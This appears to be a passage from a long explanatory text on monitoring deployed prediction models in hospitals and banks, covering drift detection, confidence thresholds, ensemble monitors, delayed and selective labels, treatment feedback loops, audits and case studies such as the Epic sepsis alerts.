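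Recording more inputs can sometimes turn concept drift into covariate shift. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination and would greatly overestimate the risk afterwards. If the records omit vaccination, patients with the same recorded data have a lower risk than before. If the records include it, the monitor can detect that vaccinated patients have appeared, even though the model never learned how vaccination affects risk.

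Otherwise a monitor has to rely on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

| Assumption | What unlabelled data then reveal | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The risk for given inputs is unchanged | Whether new cases fall where the model is unreliable | A new diagnostic guideline |
| Cases of each outcome look as before | The new frequency of the outcome | A flu strain that causes less fever |
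| The scores are still calibrated | The model's current accuracy | Flu season, with a model calibrated in October |
| Any change in risk also changes the inputs | That something has changed, but not how much harm it does | Doctors treat the same patients more effectively |

The second assumption yields the most precise answer. If the flu model still catches 80% of patients with flu and wrongly flags 10% of the others, a flagged share of 27.5% implies a prevalence of

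(27.5 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 25%

which is the true January figure. But the flagged share would also be 27.5% if prevalence were still 5% and the model had begun to flag 24.7% of the patients without flu. In the first case the hospital has an outbreak and a sound model, and in the second it has no outbreak and a faulty one. Other features of the inputs might make one explanation more plausible, but only outcomes can settle which is right.

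Signals from people do not depend on the first premise. A radiologist who rejects an output may know the patient's history or have seen an earlier scan, so the rejection can carry information about the outcome that the model's inputs lack. This information is less reliable when readers judge less independently of the model. If agreement rises because readers have stopped checking the outputs, as might have happened at the second NHS trust, the model could become less accurate while the agreement rate keeps rising.

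## Flagging a single doubtful output

An alarm about a stream of outputs can show that a model has begun to make more errors, but it doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. An alarm about a single case has to identify the wrong output in time for somebody to check it before it affects a patient or a payment. It should also catch errors that drift didn't cause, such as the bleeds that the Geneva detector missed in ordinary operation.

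A monitor that checks one case at a time needs a strong signal from that case, while a monitor that tracks a stream of cases can add up weak signals. Zamzmi and colleagues simulated a hospital that receives 100 CT slices a day, of which at most 1% were in the wrong plane for the first month and 3–5% after that. Limits of three standard deviations applied to each slice caught 98.5% of the wrong-plane slices. The same kind of limit applied to daily averages raised no alarm until day 34, because a few wrong-plane slices barely change the average of 100 slices. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart of the daily averages detected the change within two days.

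### Distance from familiar cases

An out-of-distribution score measures how far an input lies from the reference cases. The Mahalanobis distance is one such score. Another is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings A and B:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Zamzmi and colleagues used it to compare each image's embedding with the average reference embedding. The choice of embedding mattered far more than the choice of distance. When the embeddings came from a network trained only to compress and rebuild images, the limits caught 1.4% of the wrong-plane slices.

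Detecting subtler differences causes more false alarms. The limits that caught 85% of children's chest X-rays also flagged 15% of adult ones. If one X-ray in 100 is a child's, 10,000 X-rays will produce about 85 correct flags and about 1,500 false ones. Even a correct flag shows only that the image is unusual, and the monitored model may still have classified it correctly.

A network can also represent unfamiliar inputs much like familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats, so their embeddings overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54.

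### Confident errors

A simpler method is to send a person every output whose confidence falls below a threshold. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, tried this with a Siemens prototype on 2,960 head scans in Würzburg. The prototype found 294 of 314 bleeds and gave each output a confidence between 50% and 100%. Treating every output below 60% as suspicious would have sent 73 more scans for review and left 16 missed bleeds instead of 20. The paper reports a reduction of three, which doesn't match its totals. The team chose the threshold using these same scans, so it may work less well on new ones.

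About four-fifths of the missed bleeds came with a confidence of 60% or more. Another head-scan model, described in *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm*, could withhold a prediction, and did so for 168 of 1,000 emergency scans. Those 168 were well worth a second look, since about 54 of them showed a bleed or another urgent abnormality. But so did about 44 of the 729 scans that the model rated as low risk.

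One cause of confident errors is that a model extends its rule beyond the data that supported it. Suppose a fraud model learned from payments under €500 and computes

z = −4 + amount/100, probability of fraud = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A €100 payment gets a probability of 5%, and a €400 payment gets 50%. A €1,400 rent payment gets 99.995%, although the model's training data included no payment of that size. The formula gives more confident probabilities the further a payment is from the 50% point, whether or not there are data for payments of that size.

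Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, can be highly confident on inputs far from their training data. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend to infinity, so along almost any line away from the origin, the gap between the classes' scores eventually keeps growing. Under a mild condition, for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a multiple αx on which the network's confidence is at least 1 − ε. Rescaling the confidence afterwards does not remove the problem.

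The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but image classifiers also make confident errors in experiments. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of images from unfamiliar classes. The classifiers were often unsure about familiar images too, especially those with several objects. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for detecting errors, because ambiguous cases are often worth checking.

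A scan with a faint bleed is still an ordinary input. If the network cannot distinguish it from a normal scan, it will report "no bleed" with high confidence, and a confidence threshold will not catch the error.

### Five networks beside a bleed detector

Comparing an output with those of other models provides evidence that the monitored model's own confidence cannot. The Stanford team that ran five networks beside a commercial bleed detector published this method in October 2025 as the Ensemble Monitoring Model. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the five networks have different architectures and reach their answers independently. The number of networks that agree with the detector is compared with thresholds to determine whether confidence in its output is increased, similar or decreased. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE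 lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that the radiologist receives the result as a green, yellow or red signal.

The team tested the monitor on more than 2,900 head scans, using both a commercial detector cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration and an open-source one. They judged positive outputs ("bleed") and negative outputs ("no bleed") separately, at bleed rates of 30% (typical of emergency patients), 15% (in-patients) and 5% (out-patients).

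The monitor increased accuracy on positive outputs by up to 38.57%, with a false-alarm rate below 1% at every bleed rate. The increase is relative, so a gain of that size would raise the share of correct positives from 50% to 69%, for example. A hospital benefits only if the radiologist who sees the signal then finds the mistake.

Flagging helped less with negative outputs. Carey reports that they were already 93% accurate at a bleed rate of 15% and 98% accurate at 5%, which left few errors to catch. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports a net gain at the emergency rate, but at the lower rates the burden of unnecessary reviews outweighed the improvement.

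### Few errors, many flags

The difference follows from how rare the errors are. Take 10,000 negative outputs of which 200 are wrong, the same 2% error rate as at Stanford's lowest bleed rate. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones:

- wrong outputs flagged: 0.80 × 200 = 160
- right outputs flagged: 0.10 × 9,800 = 980

Staff receive 1,140 flags, and only 14% of them are real errors. In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs flagged and a the share of right outputs flagged, then

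share of flags that are real errors = e × s / (e × s + (1 − e) × a)

When bleeds are rare, a larger share of positive outputs and a smaller share of negative outputs are wrong. The table shows the same hypothetical monitor applied to a detector with a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports these pooled figures.

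| Scans with a bleed | Positive outputs that are wrong | Flags on positives that are real errors | Negative outputs that are wrong | Flags on negatives that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 48% | 2.4% | 17% |
| 15% | 22% | 69% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 5% | 49% | 88% | 0.3% | 2% |

Positive outputs are also less common, so false alarms about them take up less time. If 5% of scans show a bleed, then per 1,000 scans the monitor would raise about five false alarms on positive outputs and 91 on negative ones. A hospital could reasonably switch on alerts for positive outputs everywhere and for negative outputs only in the emergency department.

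A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Suppose a stricter setting flags 50% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the right ones among the original 10,000. Staff then get 198 flags, of which 100 (51%) are real errors, but the monitor misses 100 errors instead of 40.

### A cost rule for the threshold

Which setting is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary check. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, B the net benefit of catching a wrong output and C the cost of checking a right one. A flag is worthwhile when

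p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p/(1 − p) > C/B

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the same reasoning to biopsies. A man whose threshold for having a biopsy is a 20% risk of cancer implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. If catching a missed bleed is worth 20 unnecessary checks, a monitor should flag any output with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of being wrong.

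A hospital choosing between two settings should compare the extra errors the looser one catches with the extra false alarms it raises. In the example, the looser setting catches 60 more errors and raises 882 more false alarms, or 14.7 for each extra error. It is the better choice if catching an error is worth 20 unnecessary checks, but not if it is worth ten, even though at ten its 160 catches would still outweigh its 980 false alarms. By the same calculation, the 60% threshold in Würzburg led to between 17 and 23 unnecessary reviews for each extra bleed found, which many hospitals would probably accept.

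C. K. Chow published an older version of the rule in 1970 for models that can decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a form in which both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c. The model should answer only if the probability of a positive case is above 1 − c or below c. With c = 0.2, people decide the cases with probabilities between 20% and 80%. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, so it doesn't protect against confident errors. It also needs adjusting for bleeds, because a miss usually does more harm than a false positive.

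For payments, the benefit of a check depends on the amount. Suppose a phone call to a cardholder costs €5 and prevents the whole loss if the payment is fraudulent. For the €60 payment with a score of 0.04, the expected saving is €2.40, so the call isn't worth making. For a €600 payment with the same score, the expected saving is €24, so the call is worth making. Staff time also limits how many checks are possible. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) studies fraud alerts on applications, where each reviewer can handle only so many cases and wrongly rejecting an honest applicant also has a cost. When reviewers can't make every worthwhile check, they should start with those that save the most per minute of work, which in effect raises the threshold on busy days.

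### Shared blind spots

A monitor built from similar models and data may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. If five networks were each wrong on 20% of scans, independently of the detector and of each other, at least three would agree with a wrong output only about 6% of the time. But if 30% of the detector's errors involve bleeds too faint for any of the networks to detect, the monitor misses those as well, and its overall miss rate rises to 34%. Using 15 networks would cut the 6% to about 0.4% but would not help with the faint bleeds.

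Using a different type of model does not guarantee different errors. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) used two types of model to predict hospital readmission from the records of patients with diabetes. One combined the votes of many decision trees, and the other compared each patient with the most similar past patients. The models disagreed on 45% of patients, far too many for staff to review, yet 39% of the system's errors occurred when they agreed. The dangerous errors were those that understated a patient's risk, and 80% of them also occurred when the models agreed. That figure is high partly because the system was designed to adopt the more severe prediction whenever the models disagreed.

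McDonnell and colleagues then replaced the look-up model with a third type. On the hospital data, disagreement fell to 21% and dangerous errors became more common, because the new model tended to fail on the same patients as the decision trees. On network-attack data, the same replacement increased disagreement and reduced dangerous errors. A hospital therefore has to use labelled cases to measure how often its monitor and the model being monitored are wrong on the same cases. Such shared errors may become more common as models improve, since both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes.

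The Stanford monitor's errors partly support the objection. Fang and colleagues report that they typically involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled blood. More training data would probably not remove these errors, because performance began to level off at about a quarter of the training set, or 4,592 patients. Radiologists also find these scans difficult, so looking at the image again may not resolve the doubt. An earlier scan, a follow-up scan or the patient's symptoms could help more than adding a sixth network. The monitor also performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups, which the team attributes to gaps or mismatches in the training data.

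Stanford Medicine reports that the monitor missed a wrong output in only 4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all scans, most of which the detector read correctly. The Geneva detector was wrong on about 7% of its scans, so a monitor there that missed errors on 4% of all scans would miss more than half of the detector's mistakes. Although a red signal is therefore a good reason to recheck a scan, a green signal does little to justify checking it less carefully. More than half of the Stanford scans received a green signal.

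## Outcomes that arrive late, never, or altered by the model

The Stanford team could count the errors its monitor missed because every scan had an outcome label. Few deployed systems have a label for every case. Card disputes arrive over weeks, and a lender never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. A patient who stays well after an alert may have been in no danger, or the alert may have prompted treatment that worked. Accuracy calculated from such outcomes can be misleading even when every label is correct.

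### Where the time goes

The time between the start of a deviation and the moment somebody acts on it has three parts:

total delay = wait for labels + accumulation of evidence + human response

Suppose a bank suffers 20 card frauds a day, and its model flags 60% of them. Thieves then change their methods, and the model flags only 50%. The bank waits 28 days before classing a payment as fraudulent or legitimate, by which time nearly all disputes have arrived. By Lorden's formula, a CUSUM chart with one false alarm per 10,000 frauds (about one every 16 months) needs about 450 frauds, or 23 days' worth, to detect the fall. If staff take five more days to confirm the problem and adjust the model, the whole process takes 56 days, including the 28-day wait. In that time the model misses about 112 frauds that it would previously have flagged.

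A better statistical method could shorten only the 23 days. Even a monitor that detected the change from a single fraud would leave the bank exposed for about 33 days.

The bank could use labels as they arrive, but early labels make the model look better than it is. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* reports that investigators confirm many flagged frauds within days, while missed frauds are found only when cardholders report them, sometimes weeks later. Suppose that after seven days the bank has labels for 90% of the flagged frauds and 30% of the missed ones. Of 100 frauds, the bank then knows of 54 that the model flagged and 12 that the model missed, so the model appears to catch 82% instead of 60%. After the thieves change their methods, the same calculation gives 75%. The bank can still detect the change if it compares seven-day figures only with other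 seven-day figures, and if cardholders keep disputing payments at the same speed.

Whether early labels save time depends on the size of the change. These are the delays before the human response, with false alarms equally rare in every case:

| Fall in the share of frauds flagged | Using labels after 28 days | Using labels after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 51 days | 58 days |
| 60% to 20% | 29 days | 10 days |

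With early labels, detecting a collapse takes about a third of the time it takes with later labels. Detecting the smaller fall takes longer with early labels because they provide weaker evidence, and collecting enough of them adds more days than the shorter wait saves.

Hospitals face the same choice with surrogate outcomes, which arrive sooner than the outcome of interest. Feng and colleagues suggest checking a model of 30-day survival against five-day survival. They allow a rougher surrogate than would be acceptable in a drug trial, because a false alarm does less harm in monitoring. Suppose ten patients a week die within 30 days, four of them within five days. A monitor that needs ten deaths to detect a change takes about 37 days with the 30-day outcome and 23 with the five-day outcome. If it needs 40 deaths, the five-day outcome is slower, taking 75 days compared with 58 for the 30-day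 outcome.

### Labels that depend on the decision

A lender receives 10,000 applications, approves 8,000 and later records 240 defaults, a default rate of 3%. If it had approved everyone, the rate would have been somewhere between 2.4% (if all 2,000 declined applicants repaid) and 22.4% (if none did). Waiting does not narrow this range, because the declined applicants have no loan to repay or default on. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the model begins to reject good borrowers, the lender cannot detect the mistake from its default data. If the lender becomes stricter, its default rate will probably fall, which may make the model appear to have improved.

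Card companies eventually get some label for most payments, but how soon it arrives depends on the model's score. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues believed their 2015 conference paper was the first to study fraud detection under this condition. In their set-up, investigators label all recent payments on the cards they check, and labels for other payments arrive a week or more later.

In the longer study that followed, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues treated the two kinds of label as samples from different populations, because investigators check only risky cards and the labels that arrive later may be out of date. Training a separate classifier on each kind and averaging their predictions gave more precise alerts than training one classifier on the pooled data. The classifier trained only on investigators' labels was by far the worst at ranking all payments, because its training data included so few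 ordinary ones.

The same bias affects monitoring. Suppose investigators check 100 cards and find fraud on 40, on a day when thieves are using 50 cards. The alerts have a precision of 40%, and the model has found 80% of the compromised cards. A month later, thieves are using 100 cards, and investigators check another 100 and find fraud on 60. Precision has risen to 60%, but the share of compromised cards found has fallen to 60%. The bank knows the precision within a day but learns the total number of compromised cards only after the disputes arrive, so at first it sees only the improvement. In the real data, precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most compromised cards.

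Statisticians often correct a biased sample by weighting each case in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied this correction to investigators' labels, the alerts became less precise. Investigators were most likely to check the payments most likely to be fraud, so the correction gave those payments the least weight. The correction did work in a control experiment that drew labelled payments at random from those above €500. Weighting also cannot correct for payments that have no chance of selection, such as those that rank far below the investigators' daily limit.

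The researchers thought it unrealistic to ask investigators to check cards just to gather information, because each of these checks would take the place of one on a riskier card. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) still explored that option, keeping the two classifiers and adding active learning, in which an algorithm helps choose the transactions that people label.

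### When treatment prevents the event

Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of a dangerous drop in blood pressure if untreated. Its alerts prompt treatment that halves the risk, so 20 patients have a drop instead of 40. The observed rate is half the predicted rate, so the model looks badly calibrated even though every prediction was right. Feng and colleagues conclude that the more effective a clinical AI tool is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade.

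The hospital would also see 20 events if the true risk were 20% and the treatment did nothing. Treatment can reverse the apparent direction of an error. If the true risk rises to 60%, treatment cuts the events from 60 to 30. The model still predicts 40, which looks too high against the 30 observed events but is a third below the 60 that would have occurred without treatment.

When clinicians treat the patients whom a model marks as high risk, its positive predictions look less reliable than they are, while its negative predictions look more reliable because the patients left untreated tend to be at lower risk. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) describe this effect in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*.

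Recalibrating the model on these outcomes can harm patients. A model refitted to the 20 events would give the next such patients a score of 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, those patients would get neither an alert nor the treatment, and 40 in every 100 would again have the event. Davis and colleagues warn that such updates can remove useful signals from a model.

The hospital at Vanderbilt judges its quality of care using a model that predicts readmission. In a study of the model, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no trend for two and a half years and may have begun to fall in the last year. A lower ratio could mean that care had improved or that the model had lost calibration. Readmissions to other hospitals would not appear in Vanderbilt's records.

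### Estimating the risk without treatment

Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, has studied several remedies with colleagues there and at the US Food and Drug Administration. The remedies are mostly ways to estimate how often the event would have occurred under standard care.

Statistically, the cleanest method is to withhold predictions from clinicians for a random selection of patients. These patients resemble the others, so their outcomes give an unbiased test of the model, but some of them miss a treatment that would have helped. To distinguish a true risk of 30% from a predicted 40%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, a hospital needs about 140 patients without alerts. If the model is right, 56 of them have the event, instead of the 28 expected with alerts. Feng and colleagues say that the ethics of withholding need scrutiny, and that hospital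 quality programmes usually consider only minor variations on standard care.

Causal adjustment avoids this by learning from patients whom clinicians chose not to treat. Suppose they treat 80 of 100 patients with a score of 40%, and 8 of the other 20 have the event. Each untreated patient then stands in for five, which gives an estimate of 40 events per 100. The method, called inverse propensity weighting, depends on two assumptions:

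- **Conditional exchangeability:** among patients with the same recorded data, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. If clinicians leave out patients who look well in ways that nobody records, the estimate will be too low.
- **Positivity:** every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If clinicians treat 98 of the 100, each remaining patient stands in for 50, and a single event moves the estimate from 0 to 50.

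A hospital cannot confirm the first assumption from its data. Feng and colleagues note that the second is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because clinicians then follow the model more closely. The hospital must also spend time after deployment learning how clinicians assign treatment before it can start monitoring.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid the weights. They monitor only untreated patients and compare outcomes with predictions at each level of predicted risk. An overall measure such as AUC would be biased, because most untreated patients have low scores. The comparison at a given score remains valid under conditional exchangeability. It can also detect changes under a different assumption, that the selection bias stays constant:

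(risk without treatment, all patients at score q) − (event rate, untreated patients at score q) = h(q)

where h(q) may differ between scores but not over time. Suppose untreated patients with a score of 40% have the event only 30% of the time, because clinicians treat the sickest. If that rate rises to 38%, the risk for all patients with that score has also risen by eight points. But if clinicians start to treat more of the sickest patients at the same moment, the rise may be partly or wholly hidden. In a simulation of this worst case, the monitor's power to detect the change fell by 30%.

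Heavy reliance on the model can also delay an alarm. In another simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When risk changed most among the highest-risk patients, detection took much longer because very few of those patients remained in the monitored group. When risk changed at both ends of the scale, reliance on the model made little difference to detection time.

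Feng and colleagues also tried the method on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020, although the chart had started to climb in May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. A change in drug practice could break the method's assumptions about who goes untreated, so the alarm does not establish that the model had deteriorated. The team had also allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

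In the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues simulated a readmission model in which patients flagged as high-risk might get a follow-up appointment within five days. They compared a naive CUSUM monitor, which ignores treatment, with six that account for it. The naive monitor was the fastest to detect the change when risk rose for everybody, partly because follow-up had already lowered the apparent accuracy of the model's positive predictions. In other settings it could be among the slowest.

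Four of the six monitors tracked the reliability of positive and negative predictions separately for each treatment. The other two, which were the strongest, pooled patients on both treatments. They compared each outcome with the risk predicted for the treatment the patient received, and looked for predictions that were too extreme in any group of patients. This approach needs a model that predicts risk under each treatment. With ordinary hospital records it also needs conditional exchangeability, but it does not need positivity or a start-up period to study clinicians' choices. But an alarm is harder to interpret, because it may come from a small group for which the model was never well calibrated.

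Assigning follow-up appointments at random sped up detection only when risk changed among patients who got an appointment. When risk changed among patients who did not, random assignment slowed detection, because it left fewer patients without follow-up than clinicians' own decisions did. A hospital could therefore randomise appointments despite the ethical objections and detect a problem later than if clinicians had decided.

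### Random audits

Selective labels have a more direct remedy. Staff pick cases at random, whatever the model's output, and establish the truth about each. To distinguish a raised error rate p₁ from a normal rate p₀, they need about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

cases. The two constants correspond to a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power).

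| Normal error rate | Raised error rate | Cases to review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 390 |
| 2% | 3% | 1,400 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 4,000 |

With 390 cases, staff would expect about 8 errors at the normal rate and 16 at the raised one, and would raise an alert at 13. A team that reviews 20 cases each working day would finish in four weeks. The 4,000 cases needed for the rarer error would take the same team 40 weeks. Reviewing the riskiest cases instead would find more errors but would not show the overall rate.

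Auditing declined loan applications is expensive because the lender has to make the loans. If it lends €5,000 each to 390 randomly chosen applicants whom the model rejected, and 20% default without repaying anything, it loses €390,000 before counting interest from the other borrowers.

Audit results also age while the labels arrive. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no quantity of past audits can guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about change. Two situations can agree on every label received so far, while all the automatically approved payments still awaiting labels are genuine in one and fraudulent in the other. Deng therefore lets a bank approve a group of payments automatically only if

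U + L × (average age of the audits) ≤ α

U is an upper confidence limit on the error rate, L is the fastest rise in risk that the bank assumes is possible, and α is the highest error rate the bank will accept.

In one test, Deng simulated audits on historical online payments. On the first test day, 6,643 audited payments had labels, with an average age of 15 days, and 85 were fraudulent. With L set to zero, U was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the method approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments without review, of which 1.48% were fraudulent. An assumed rise of more than 0.006 percentage points a day would have ruled out automatic approval for that group.

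The result therefore depends heavily on L. Over the whole test, the share of payments handled automatically was 84% with L set to zero and 5% with L set to 0.05 points a day. Past audits were too sparse to provide a useful value for L. In a separate simulation of unsafe conditions, the method wrongly allowed automation up to 4% of the time when L was correct and up to 61% of the time when L was set to half its true value.

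Deng also found that more auditing does not always mean more work. When labels for the online payments arrived after three days, auditing 5% of payments left staff to review 27% of them in total, because the evidence supported less automation. Staff reviewed 23% when 10% were audited and 38% when 30% were audited. Delay could also greatly reduce automation. On a two-day set of card payments with 10% audited, the evidence supported automation 25.4% of the time when labels were immediate and 2.9% when they took seven hours.

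### What operational records can support

Alerts, overrides, complaints and incident reports give hospitals and banks far more records than audits do. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (September 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues argue that people often treat such records as if they were designed to compare systems. Their main example is self-driving cars. California collected reports of disengagements, when a test car left autonomous mode, but companies tested on different roads and in different conditions, so a company with fewer disengagements did not necessarily have the safer car. Federal crash reports have the further limitation that they do not adjust for distance driven.

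Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators first state the claim they want to make, then write an "evaluation contract" for it. The contract specifies the ability being evaluated, the outcome that represents it, the number of opportunities for failure and the conditions to which the claim applies. It also documents how events enter the records, who controls the data and how the comparison is made. Suppose one hospital logs 12 missed bleeds and another logs 30. If the first treated 100 patients with bleeds and the second 400, the second has the lower miss rate, 7.5% against 12%. But the rates aren't comparable if the second hospital logs only the misses that changed a patient's treatment.

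The proposal is conceptual and untested, and Lin and colleagues say that its use outside driving needs further study. It also concerns comparisons between systems, whereas most monitors compare a model with its own past. Comparing a model with itself removes some differences in conditions and definitions, but changes in how outcomes are recorded remain a problem. If a bank's new app lets customers dispute a payment with one tap, disputes may rise even if the fraud model is as accurate as before.

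Outside evaluation is also difficult because the operator usually holds the most complete data and has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues favour disclosure of methods, external audits and controlled access to the data over excluding the operator. They also want organisations to decide what to record before deployment, because some evidence cannot be recovered later. A hospital that never logged which clinicians saw an alert, or what treatment followed, cannot separate the model's errors from the effects of treatment.

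## Monitoring in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model scores each in-patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. It comes from a company that supplies records software to many US hospitals. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts. Nurses had complained that there were too many.

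In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression against the model's records at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

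The weekly figures can be used to calculate when a simple control chart would have raised an alarm. The limits below are three standard deviations above the average of the eight weeks before the first case.

| Week | Patients | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
| Upper limit | – | 1,047 | 10.3% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
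| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |

A chart of the share of patients with alerts would have triggered an alarm two weeks before a chart of the number of alerts, which crossed its limit at about the time Michigan paused the alerts. Emptying wards would have caused the early alarm, since the number of alerts that week was slightly below normal. It would still have given staff a reason to check the model before the number of alerts rose. These figures are pooled across hospitals, and a single hospital's chart would be noisier.

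Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and neither chart could have shown whether it had fallen. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the alerts may have been correct. But even correct alerts take up nurses' time, and hospitals had designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, not viral ones such as COVID-19. Michigan therefore based its decision on workload and usefulness, before anyone could know the model's error rate.

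Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 during 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and results differed widely between institutions. Only a small share of alerts were correct, and the alert burden was heavy. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients. Many hospitals have not done this with such tools.

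### Control charts on a live model

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial of control charts on a live hospital model. The model predicts the results of blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood. Emergency doctors order many cultures that come back negative or contaminated, and the predictions are meant to let doctors skip the test for patients at low risk. The model ran inside the records system of Amsterdam University Medical Centers from October 2021 to September 2022 and covered 3,035 emergency visits. Doctors could not see its predictions, so it did not affect who was tested or treated.

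Each month the team calculated the AUC, the Brier score and a third measure that focuses on positive cases. They plotted each on two Shewhart-type charts, one for the monthly value and one for the change from the previous month. They made the same charts for patient characteristics, such as the share admitted to hospital.

All performance measures stayed within their limits during the year. The AUC averaged 0.78, in line with earlier validations, even though 328 of the patients had COVID-19, a disease absent from the model's training data. Only the hospital admission rate, which declined over the year, fell outside its limits. The hospital had begun to relax its COVID-19 rules in early 2022, and the team thinks this explains much of the decline. They concluded that the model needed no recalibration.

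However, the charts could have missed a moderate decline. Only about 34 cultures a month were positive, so chance alone gives the monthly AUC a standard deviation of about 0.05. A limit three standard deviations below the average would be near 0.63. If the model's true AUC had dropped to 0.70, only about one month in ten would have fallen below that limit, and detection would have taken more than nine months on average. The monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, and none triggered a signal. The team also calculated the limits from the same 12 months they were checking, so a decline during the year would have widened the limits.

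Schinkel and colleagues take the stable Brier score of 0.10 as a sign of good calibration, but it is weak evidence. A model that gave every patient the average risk of 13.4% would score 0.116.

To protect privacy, the software that hosted the model did not store its inputs by default. The team could extend the performance charts to February 2023 but had no information on the patients after September 2022, so they could not have investigated an alarm in those later months. Another problem is that labels will become selective once doctors use the model to decide whom to test. The team planned a randomised trial with the same charts. Doctors in the control group would decide without the model, so that group would still supply labels for low-risk patients.

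### Stanford's monitoring plans

Michigan had to decide what to do about its sepsis model after the complaints had started. Stanford Health Care tries to settle such questions beforehand. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, a paper first posted in December 2025 and revised in January 2026, divide monitoring into three parts:

- **System integrity:** whether the software runs without errors, and whether changes to other hospital systems have disturbed it.
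- **Performance:** whether its outputs stay accurate as medical practice and the data change.
- **Impact:** whether it still benefits patients and clinicians.

For each part, a monitoring plan specifies the metric, when it will be reviewed, who must act if it changes and what they must do. The hospital uses the results to decide which systems to update, modify or retire.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that Stanford monitors in this way. One uses a large language model, a program that processes and generates text, to read medical records and pick out patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians then record whether they agree. The metrics in the table are Stanford's, but the dates, people and actions are illustrative.

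| Part | Metric | Review | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Records processed, failed requests, response time | Daily | IT engineer | Pause the screen if more than 2% of requests fail |
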